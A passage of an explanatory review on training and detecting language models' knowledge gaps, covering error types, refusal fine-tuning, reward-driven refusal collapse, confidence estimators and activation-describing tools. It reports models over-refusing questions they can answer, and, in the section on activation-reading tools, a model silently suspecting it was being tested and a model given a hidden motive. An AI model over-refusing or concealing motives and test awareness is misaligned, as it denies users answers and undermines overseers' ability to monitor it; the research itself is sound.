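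They looked for both kinds of error in 12,293 incomplete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. An incorrect answer does not show by itself which kind of error it is, so they sorted the errors by interfering with the model:

1. The model reads a sentence such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and the researchers record the probability of every possible next token.
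2. They run the sentence again but block attention to the person's name, so the model has to choose the next token without the information it gathered there.
3. They measure how far the probabilities have moved.
4. They average this measure over all the sentences that the model completed correctly. An error above the average counts as associated, and any other error counts as unassociated.

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after blocking, and *M* is their average, it is

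½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0, when blocking the name changes nothing, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when the probabilities with and without blocking do not overlap. Suppose blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 2%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.38. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 3% to 2%, the divergence is only about 0.0005, because the model would have made much the same guess for anyone.

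Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 sentences correctly and made 7,381 unassociated and 1,406 associated errors. Only 16% of its errors were associated, but these were concentrated on well-known people. When the researchers divided people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, associated errors made up 1% of all completions in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular, where they were almost 30% of the errors.

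The average is a rough dividing line, because an error just below it may also depend heavily on the name. The sorting guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in how much they depend on attention to the name. But Cheang and colleagues found a similar resemblance in tests that were not used for the sorting, in which they corrupted the activations at the name or at the last token.

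They then tested how well several detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers:

| Information used by the detector | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
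| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B, and Mistral's show a similar gap. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, which it does both when it correctly recalls a fact and when it makes an associated error. The best detector still does better than chance on associated errors, so the activations contain a little information about whether the recalled answer is true.

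Finally, they trained Llama to refuse, using 1,000 sentences with its original correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals in place of the answers. It then refused 82% of new unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of associated errors, about the same rate as for sentences it had previously completed correctly (29.5%).

A separate copy trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of common features among associated errors. In one of the later layers, the activations at the last token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for associated errors and 0.5 for unassociated ones, where 1 means the same direction. The model can more easily learn one response to unassociated errors because their activations are more alike.

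The first copy wrongly refused many correct answers even though a signal was available to distinguish them from unassociated errors. In the same study, a detector used as a yes-or-no test caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged only 7.5% of correct answers. The fine-tuned model caught slightly fewer of these errors and wrongly refused almost four times as many correct answers as the detector flagged. The training was light, making a single pass over 2,000 examples and adjusting only a small set of added parameters, so more training might narrow this difference.

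The study covers two small models, which complete sentences about four kinds of personal fact. It does not test assistants that reason before answering. Such an assistant might write "Chicago", recall a sentence about Obama's childhood in Hawaii, and correct itself.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

The training labels can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues give the example of a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A model that answers "mathematics" is also right, but a program would mark the answer wrong and make "I don't know" the training target. Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. An and colleagues call the noisy region near the knowledge boundary a "gray zone", and their method, GeoDe, removes it from the training data:

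1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers train a probe on its activations at the end of each question to predict whether it will answer correctly.
2. The probe computes a score **w**·**x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score predicts a correct answer. Dividing the score by the length of **w** gives the question's distance from the probe's dividing line.
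3. The researchers calculate this distance for the remaining training questions and keep the 25% that are farthest from the line on either side.
4. They fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to the questions with positive scores and "I don't know" to those with negative scores.

The probe's results support the idea of a gray zone. Its AUROC was below 0.6, close to guessing, on the tenth of questions nearest the line, and the probe was more accurate on questions farther away.

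An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning's usual labels. Their overall score combines two F1 scores, one for correctly answering the questions the original model could answer and one for abstaining on the rest. An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Test set | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning → GeoDe | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning → GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 77.6 |
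| Natural Questions | 58.7 → 64.0 | 58.7 → 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 → 68.3 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 → 30.7 | 21.0 → 21.7 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. To test the gray zone more directly, the researchers trained Qwen on different quarters of the data. It scored 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the quarter of questions farthest from the line, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. If noisy labels were the main obstacle, training on the noisiest quarter should have lowered the score much more. Discarding too much data had a larger effect, since keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions lowered the score to 68.1.

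Filtering could also make the model more likely to learn the name rule. If the probe mostly detects familiarity, questions the model gets wrong about famous people will often fall near the line or on its "known" side. GeoDe removes the questions near the line and trains the model to answer those far enough on the known side. Either way, the training set loses refusals that could have taught the model to check the fact as well as the name. An and colleagues did not test for this effect.

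In a small experiment described in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse to act on claims with inadequate evidence. The model wrongly refused 8.9% of 281 sound claims before training and 1.1% afterwards. When Yin shuffled the training responses among the prompts, making the labels wrong almost everywhere, the trained model wrongly refused 91.1%. An automatic judge produced these figures, and most of the test claims came from the same families of tasks as the training data. Shuffling is also much more destructive than occasional wrong labels on borderline claims.

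### When the answer rate collapses

Noisy labels cause scattered mistakes, but a model can also stop answering almost completely. In Che and colleagues' account of this collapse, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty fade together because they share the factor σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)), where σ(*v*) is the probability of answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, and 0.00002 when it answers 0.002% of the time. The KL penalty's effect also grows as *v* moves away from its starting value, but *v* falls only from 0 to about −11 over this range, which is far too little to make up for the shrinking factor. A KL penalty in the reverse direction would prevent the collapse because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but developers normally use the version whose effect fades.

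Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually answered correctly and questions it usually got wrong. They then tested it on 500 other questions that it usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard training questions, so the errors on those questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones.

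In the 7-billion-parameter run that recovered, the median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before it returned to 1.0. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

Che and colleagues designed these experiments to meet the conditions for collapse. They chose a training mixture on which answering everything loses points on average, and they restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing. They did not test refusals that can appear anywhere in a response.

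*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind R-Tuning) reports a related problem with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that scores a correct answer 1 and an error −1. The researchers trained three models on each of three datasets, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. By the threshold formula, an ideal model would answer when its chance of being right was above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so its coverage should usually fall as the reward rises.

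In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by at most 5 percentage points across the three abstention rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% with the lowest reward to 46% with the highest, when it should have fallen. With an abstention reward of 0.5, the models should have answered only when they were more than 75% likely to be right, but on Natural Questions, 35% to 38% of their answers were wrong.

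These models' answer rates had become insensitive to the reward. Zhang and colleagues see this as the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, but coverage ranged from 19% to 92% across the nine combinations, so the models had not stopped answering.

Group normalization, which TruthRL also uses, may explain this better. When only one response in a group is an answer, normalization cancels the abstention reward just as it cancels the size of the error penalty. In such groups, the effective threshold is 50% whether an abstention earns −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Neither study tests whether this happened in TruthRL.

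### Larger models and more varied training questions

The explanations account for different failures, so they also predict different effects from scale and from more varied training data:

| Explanation | Main failure | Larger model | More varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest cue | Confident errors about familiar subjects and weaker refusals on new topics | Little help by itself | Helps if the questions separate familiarity from recall |
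| Associated errors | Confident errors that remain after refusal training | Fewer false associations, but the rest may be as hard to detect | Little help where right and wrong answers have similar activations |
| Noisy labels | Missed errors and false refusals near the boundary | Little help if some questions are always borderline | Averages out lucky guesses, but not consistent grading mistakes |
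| Optimization | Near-total refusal, or answer rates that ignore the reward | Prevents near-total refusal if the model answers enough training questions correctly | Helps only if it changes the share of questions the model can answer |

Some evidence suggests that using a larger model does not remove the easy cues. Seo and colleagues repeated their test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their published differences imply that the small encoder predicted the larger model's correctness on ParaRel with an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a probe on the model's activations. On new topics, the figures were about 0.53 and 0.69. The topic of a question was still a very good cue, so training on these questions would do little to make the larger model use anything else.

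More varied questions should help most if they break the link between names and refusals. A developer could include refusals for facts the model doesn't know about famous people, and correct answers for facts it does know about obscure ones. Adding refusals without this balance would not be enough. Zhou, Jin and colleagues trained their model on a set in which half the questions were unanswerable, and it learned to abstain on everything.

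Associated errors could become a larger share of the total as models improve. If a bigger model learns facts about more obscure people, it will make fewer unassociated errors, while some false associations about famous people may remain. Cheang and colleagues' popularity figures fit this, since associated errors are a much larger share of the errors about well-known people than about less-known people. But these figures compare people within one model, not models of different sizes.

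A model can have a strong internal signal and still not use it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and coding questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°). In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. The responses they examined, from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, included almost no plain refusals, though some pointed out the problem.

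The direction for impossible questions was also nearly unrelated to the one that controls safety refusals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Most of this separation existed before instruction tuning. A model can therefore have a mechanism for refusing harmful requests and a good signal for impossible questions, with little connection between them.

The evidence on label noise covers only small models. GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning on TriviaQA rose from 0.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 2.3 for the 4-billion version and 2.6 for the 8-billion version, so cleaner labels did not become less useful as model size increased.

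Scaling up a model prevents the collapse into refusal only if the training questions don't get harder at the same rate. With a penalty of 9 points per error, answering every question scores better than refusing them all only if the model gets more than 90% right. Che and colleagues point out that even with a penalty of 1, at least 33 publicly available frontier models scored below zero on a 2025 test of difficult facts. If developers trained on similarly difficult questions, even a very capable model could start in the conditions that lead to collapse.

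## How can knowledge gaps be detected without trusting the disclaimer?

Training only partly ties a model's disclaimers to its knowledge, so developers who need to detect likely errors often use a separate confidence estimator. They can use its score to decide whether to show the user the answer, a warning or the result of a web search. Estimation methods differ in how much access to the model they need and how much work they add.

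| Method | What it needs | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Token probabilities, or only text if the model writes a percentage | One short prompt |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Probe | Activations, and graded answers for training | Almost none |
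| Scoring the question before answering | Activations | One reading of the question |
| Fine-tuned estimator | The model's weights, and about a thousand graded answers | One reading of the question and answer |

### The probability of the answer

A model gives a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product falls as answers get longer. A one-token answer with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, but ten tokens with probability 0.9 each score only 0.35. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the *N* tokens:

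exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Both answers then score 1.11, and a lower value means more confidence.

Token probabilities work well for detecting knowledge gaps when each possible answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice exam. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues compared the usual multiple-choice version of the MMLU exam with an open-ended version. On the multiple-choice version, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more capable models. On the open-ended version, perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, was generally a poor guide, even in the stronger models.

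Open-ended answers are harder to score because a model divides its probability among many wordings. Suppose a model puts 90% probability on George Washington as the first US president, split equally among "Washington", "George Washington" and "President Washington". Each answer gets only 30%, which looks like doubt about the fact when only the wording is uncertain. High probabilities can also mislead. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, answer probability was no better than chance at detecting errors that came from a strong false association.

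Post-training can also make the probabilities too extreme. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's chat-trained models looked badly calibrated on several tests. Dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this. With two options, the correction turns a confidence of 99% into about 86%. It doesn't change how two-option answers rank by confidence, so for them it can improve calibration but not AUROC.

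### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers, using a score they called P(True):

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The score is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

The probability a model assigns to its choice contains more information than the choice alone. A model might label two answers "true" but assign that label 95% probability for one and 55% for the other.

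Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' scores for their own answers were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. The scores also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them, although this helped less with long answers such as computer code. Answers that the largest model (52 billion parameters) rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

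Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. A model tends to rate its own errors as plausible, probably because whatever led it to a wrong answer also affects its judgment of that answer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an additional output to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was 67%. This share is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model asked for any composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

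P(IK) changed with information in the prompt, although it was trained only on questions without added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18% without context and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's. But the refusal-trained models that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested still refused many questions when a passage contained the answer.

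Developers who can see only a model's text can ask it to write the probability that its answer is correct, as a percentage. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, these percentages ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but they were badly calibrated, even after the researchers adjusted them using separate data.

### Agreement among samples

If a model knows an answer, it should give the same one each time. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar developed, measures this agreement by meaning rather than by wording:

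1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same thing.
3. A program calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the question is where a chemist was born. Seven answers mean Vienna, two mean Graz and one means Linz. The entropy is

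−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

For another chemist, the ten answers are spread evenly over five cities, and the entropy is

−5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.61.

A developer who set the entropy limit at 1.2 would show the user the answer about the first chemist and withhold the other. The program has to group answers by meaning, because if all ten answers to each question were worded differently and it counted each wording separately, both questions would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

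The method fails when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" 80% of the time when asked where Barack Obama was born, and "Honolulu" the other 20%. Ten samples will typically split eight to two, for an entropy of 0.50. This is lower than the 0.80 for Vienna, so the wrong answer looks more reliable than one that may well be right. If the model answered "Chicago" 95% of the time, all ten samples would match in about 60% of trials, giving an entropy of 0.

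Drawing more samples doesn't help. A thousand answers would only make the estimate of the 80–20 split more precise, because they show what the model tends to answer, not where Obama was born. To detect the error, the developer needs another source of evidence, such as a search engine or a model that makes different mistakes.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten answers make 45 pairs to compare. The result depends on how much randomness the developer allows. With none, the ten answers are identical and the entropy is always 0. Kapoor and colleagues tested a related score, the share of samples in the group closest to the model's main answer, which would be 70% for Vienna. This score could be well calibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly.

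### Scoring the question before answering

The methods above that judge an answer work only after the model has written one. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues propose a score called Internal Confidence that needs only the question, and no training. The prompt asks the model to respond "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. The researchers calculate the probability of "Yes" from the model's activations, without having it write a response.

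The simplest version uses only the last layer at the last token. But in one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the most informative activations were a few layers earlier, and the best location varies between models and tasks. The researchers therefore calculate the probability at many layers and tokens, then take a weighted average. The weight of a layer at distance *d* from the last one is proportional to

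exp(−*αd*²).

With their setting of *α* = 1, the formula gives the last layer about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest about 1%. They weight tokens the same way. Earlier layers can therefore correct the final one slightly, and the method doesn't need labeled data to find the best location.

The score was tested on trivia, science questions and grade-school mathematics. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.61 when only the last layer and token were used. For Phi-3, a smaller model, averaging across layers and tokens didn't help, and both versions scored 0.60. The score was often poorly calibrated. On trivia, Qwen's scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

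The great advantage is speed. The table shows how five methods performed on the mathematics problems with the same Qwen model:

| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.685 | 25.1 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.668 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.655 | 9.8 |
| P(True) | 0.652 | 22.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.600 | 151.8 |

Chen and colleagues describe Internal Confidence as the most accurate method in this comparison, but the probability of the whole answer scored slightly higher. They also acknowledge that their method generally performs worse than methods that judge a finished answer. The difference in time matters most if the developer uses the score to decide whether the model should answer at all. A user who wants an answer has to wait for the model to write it anyway, and getting its token probabilities takes almost no extra time.

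When the score was low, the researchers either added search results to the prompt or passed the question to a larger model. With a suitable threshold, they could skip some of these expensive steps without losing accuracy. An AUROC of 0.67 is too low for reliable warnings to users, but the score can still save money when a mistake only leads to an unnecessary search.

### Learning from graded answers

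A probe also costs almost nothing to run, but it needs examples of right and wrong answers for training. Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on a model's last layer with an estimator that also adjusts the model itself. To train the fuller version, they took these steps:

1. The model answers questions drawn from 16 public datasets, and a program labels each answer right or wrong.
2. Each training example shows a question and the model's answer, then asks whether the answer is correct. The target is "i" for no or "ii" for yes.
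3. The researchers train a small set of added parameters to predict the target. They also penalize the estimator for moving far from the original model's predictions.
4. The probability of "ii" becomes the confidence score.

The estimator beat the simpler methods with about 1,000 graded answers. It kept improving with up to 20,000, but much more slowly after about 5,000. The penalty in the third step mainly improved calibration. Removing it raised the average calibration error from 10.8 to 29.9 percentage points but lowered AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.70.

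On multiple-choice questions, the probe was enough to beat the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, the estimator had to adjust the model's internal layers to do well. The adjusted model only judges answers, so the developer has to switch between two sets of weights, one for answering and one for scoring.

An estimator could learn to judge each answer, or it could learn which topics the model usually gets wrong. To test for this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training examples with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a new estimator could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as the probe but much worse than the estimator trained on the real answers, so topic and question type explain only part of the performance.

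Even the part that depends on the answer may have little to do with self-knowledge. An estimator built on Mistral 7B predicted the errors of Llama 2 7B better than one built on Llama itself. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-prediction when comparing two Anthropic models of similar ability. Both results could hold if an estimator needs mostly general knowledge of the subject and only a little knowledge specific to one model. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model knows its own limits. Such estimators are still useful to developers, who can train an open model to check a closed model's answers.

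Good confidence scores also affect how people use the answers. In a preliminary study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, whose answers came with a confidence score. People relied more on answers with high scores when the scores were informative, and largely ignored randomly generated scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

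### New subjects and formats

An estimator trained on trivia may not work for code. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training one version of the 52-billion-parameter P(IK) model on trivia alone and another on trivia plus three other tasks, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

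| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained estimator transferred surprisingly well to arithmetic, perhaps because long numbers make the hard problems obvious. On the other new tasks, it was only moderately better than chance. The GSM8K row is the fairest test of varied training because the task was new to both versions of the estimator, and training on the wider mix clearly helped there.

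Changes of format cause similar trouble. Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. The fine-tuned estimator transferred well in both directions. The probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Even a probe trained on open-ended questions did worse on them than the fine-tuned estimator trained on multiple choice. The fine-tuned estimator also worked about equally well on social science, which was almost absent from its training data. These results are encouraging, but most of the tests used exam questions with short answers.

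In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Internal Confidence) trained a detector for Google's Gemma 2 9B on one collection of hallucinations and tested it on trivia questions from another. They first found the layers where the activations for true and false answers diverge, then trained a simple classifier on the 100 sparse autoencoder features, out of 131,072, that most favor wrong answers over right ones. The detector beat earlier methods on both collections, but moving from one set of factual questions to another is a small change, and the tests used only one model.

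Larger changes remain a problem in 2026. Kamiński and colleagues' probes often still ranked questions usefully when applied to a new kind of unanswerable question, but they needed a different threshold for each kind. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a related failure on LAMBADA, where an estimator trained on trivia questions gave low scores to almost everything. Developers who use an estimator in a new field therefore need some graded answers from that field to set the threshold and check that the ranking still works.

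### Ignorance or ambiguity?

A model's answers can also disagree because the question has more than one good answer. If a user asks when *Casino Royale* came out, a model that knows both the 1967 and 2006 films might give each date half the time. The entropy is then 0.69 even though the model knows both dates, so semantic entropy can't distinguish an ambiguous question from missing knowledge. The user needs a clarifying question in the first case, whereas a web search would be more useful in the second.

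Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for a signal that separates uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by having many valid continuations. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be equally uncertain about the next word in both cases, but only the uncertainty in the first comes from missing knowledge.

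In ordinary text, nobody has labeled which words a well-informed reader could predict, so the researchers used a larger model in place of that reader. They ran Llama 7B and a larger Llama model on the same Wikipedia articles, all written after the models' training data ended, and selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. If it was also between 2 and 3, they attributed the uncertainty to the text, which allowed several plausible continuations.

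A probe on the small model's activations separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters, and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. The small model's entropy reached only 0.54. The activations therefore contain information about why the next word is uncertain, as well as how uncertain it is. The probe trained on Wikipedia also worked on discussion forums (0.88), computer code (0.82) and European Parliament proceedings (0.79).

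These scores come from an easier task than a real detector would face, because the test excluded cases where the larger model's entropy fell between the two groups. The larger model also has gaps, and when neither model has learned a fact, the method misclassifies it as open text. Uncertainty about the next token doesn't always mean uncertainty about the answer. A model can split its probability between starting with "In" and "The" even when it strongly favors the same fact either way.

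Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can label the source of their own uncertainty. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions. The answerable ones are olympiad mathematics problems and difficult factual questions that the models had to answer without a search engine. The unanswerable ones are questions with no agreed answer and mathematics problems with missing information. Each model had to reason about the question, then give an answer or one of two labels. "Data uncertain" means the question has no single answer as posed, and "model uncertain" means it has one that the model can't reach.

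For each label, the researchers calculate an F1 score from the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the model failed. Let *r* be the share of the appropriate group that gets the label, and *w* the share of the other group that wrongly gets it. The definitions then simplify to

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *w*).

A model that wrote "data uncertain" after every question would have *r* = *w* = 1 and score 67% for that label, but 0% for "model uncertain". One that chose between the labels by tossing a coin would score 50% for both. Seven of the 18 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, show the range of results:

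| Model | Factual: "data uncertain" | Factual: "model uncertain" | Mathematics: "data uncertain" | Mathematics: "model uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 4% | 73% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 68% | 41% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 49% | 60% | 90% |
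| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |

Qwen3-8B's 70% on factual questions, which Ren and colleagues call respectable, is barely above the 67% that a model would get by always attributing the problem to the question. Its 4% for "model uncertain" is more informative because, by the formula, it means that Qwen3-8B flagged its own lack of knowledge on only 2% to 4% of the factual questions it failed. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task, did so on between 17% and 34%. But more accurate models were not reliably better at recognizing their own gaps.

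The researchers conclude that extended reasoning often makes the labels worse, but this depends on the task. The average of the two scores fell in all five pairs of Qwen models on mathematics, and rose in four of the five on factual questions. They suggest that models trained for reasoning learn to respond as if a solution can be found, so they label the question as the problem when they fail to find one. This agrees with AbstentionBench, where training on solvable problems reduced abstention. But part of the fall could come from the scoring. Each model is scored only on the problems it failed, so a reasoning version that solves more problems is scored on harder ones.

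The models confused flaws in a question with their own limitations, in both directions. One problem compares how much chocolate two people make but gives no amount for either. Models often introduced a variable for the missing amount, then attributed their failure to reach an answer to their own inability. Another question is which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it often called the question vague.

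Asking the models for a reason did not seem to affect when they abstained. On GAIA, a set of factual questions, the two models examined most closely abstained about as often with the two labels as with a plain "I don't know". The decision to abstain and the explanation for it can therefore fail separately. An application that searches the web after "model uncertain" and asks the user for details after "data uncertain" would often do the wrong thing.

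Training can improve the labels. Ren and colleagues made 5,000 mathematics examples, some rewritten to be too hard and others to lack necessary information. They then rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct answers and correct labels. The model's "model uncertain" score rose from 23% to 54% on mathematics and from 8% to 21% on factual questions, although the training included no factual questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on only answerable problems lowered its "data uncertain" score on mathematics from 69% to 21%.

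UA-Bench scores what the models write, so it cannot show whether their activations distinguish ignorance from ambiguity better than their written answers do. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may label their uncertainty more accurately.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Researchers are also building tools that describe activations in words, which could reveal uncertainty that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, built from three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation from the first. The third, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

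Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. If **h** is the original activation, **ĥ** the reconstruction and **h̄** the average activation, this share is

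1 − E‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖².

The trained tools' descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation, so a faint sign of doubt could easily be in the 20% to 40% they miss.

The tool has detected suspicions and motives that models did not state. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motive, and an automated auditor discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it. Neither result concerns missing knowledge, and neither publication tests whether the descriptions distinguish questions that a model can answer from those that it can't.

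The descriptions can also include made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the details are often false while the theme is right. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Since a description such as "the model does not recognize this name" might itself be made up, a developer looking for knowledge gaps would be safer checking it against the model's answers to questions about that name.

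Even an accurate description of a model's activations might not reveal a false association. If the activations behind "Chicago" closely resemble those of correct recall, the description would indicate correct recall too.

In May 2026, Anthropic considered that the tool needed too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus over the past year from fully explaining how models work towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

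The problem is urgent because written reasoning may become less dependable evidence. Readers could see doubts in s1.1's reasoning that were missing from its answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, readers may also see fewer of their doubts.

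Tools that need less compute can read out individual concepts rather than full descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that uses a single linear calculation at each layer to list the concepts a model represents there. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did, though they present the work as preliminary. On a question with several steps, such a lens might show which intermediate fact the model got wrong, but a developer would need to know the correct fact to recognize the error.

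## Which training methods make disclaimers follow knowledge more closely?

Developers can try to train a model to write better disclaimers, or they can use a separate detector that flags likely errors without changing what the model writes. Papers on the training methods usually report fewer errors, but a model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions, so that result alone doesn't show that its disclaimers follow its knowledge more closely.

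Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of TruthRL illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

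A fair test therefore compares methods at the same coverage. Training sets the coverage of a model that learns to abstain, while a developer can give a confidence estimator outside the model any coverage by moving its threshold. Zhang and colleagues measure the trained model's coverage, set the estimator's threshold to let through the same number of answers, and compare the risks.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

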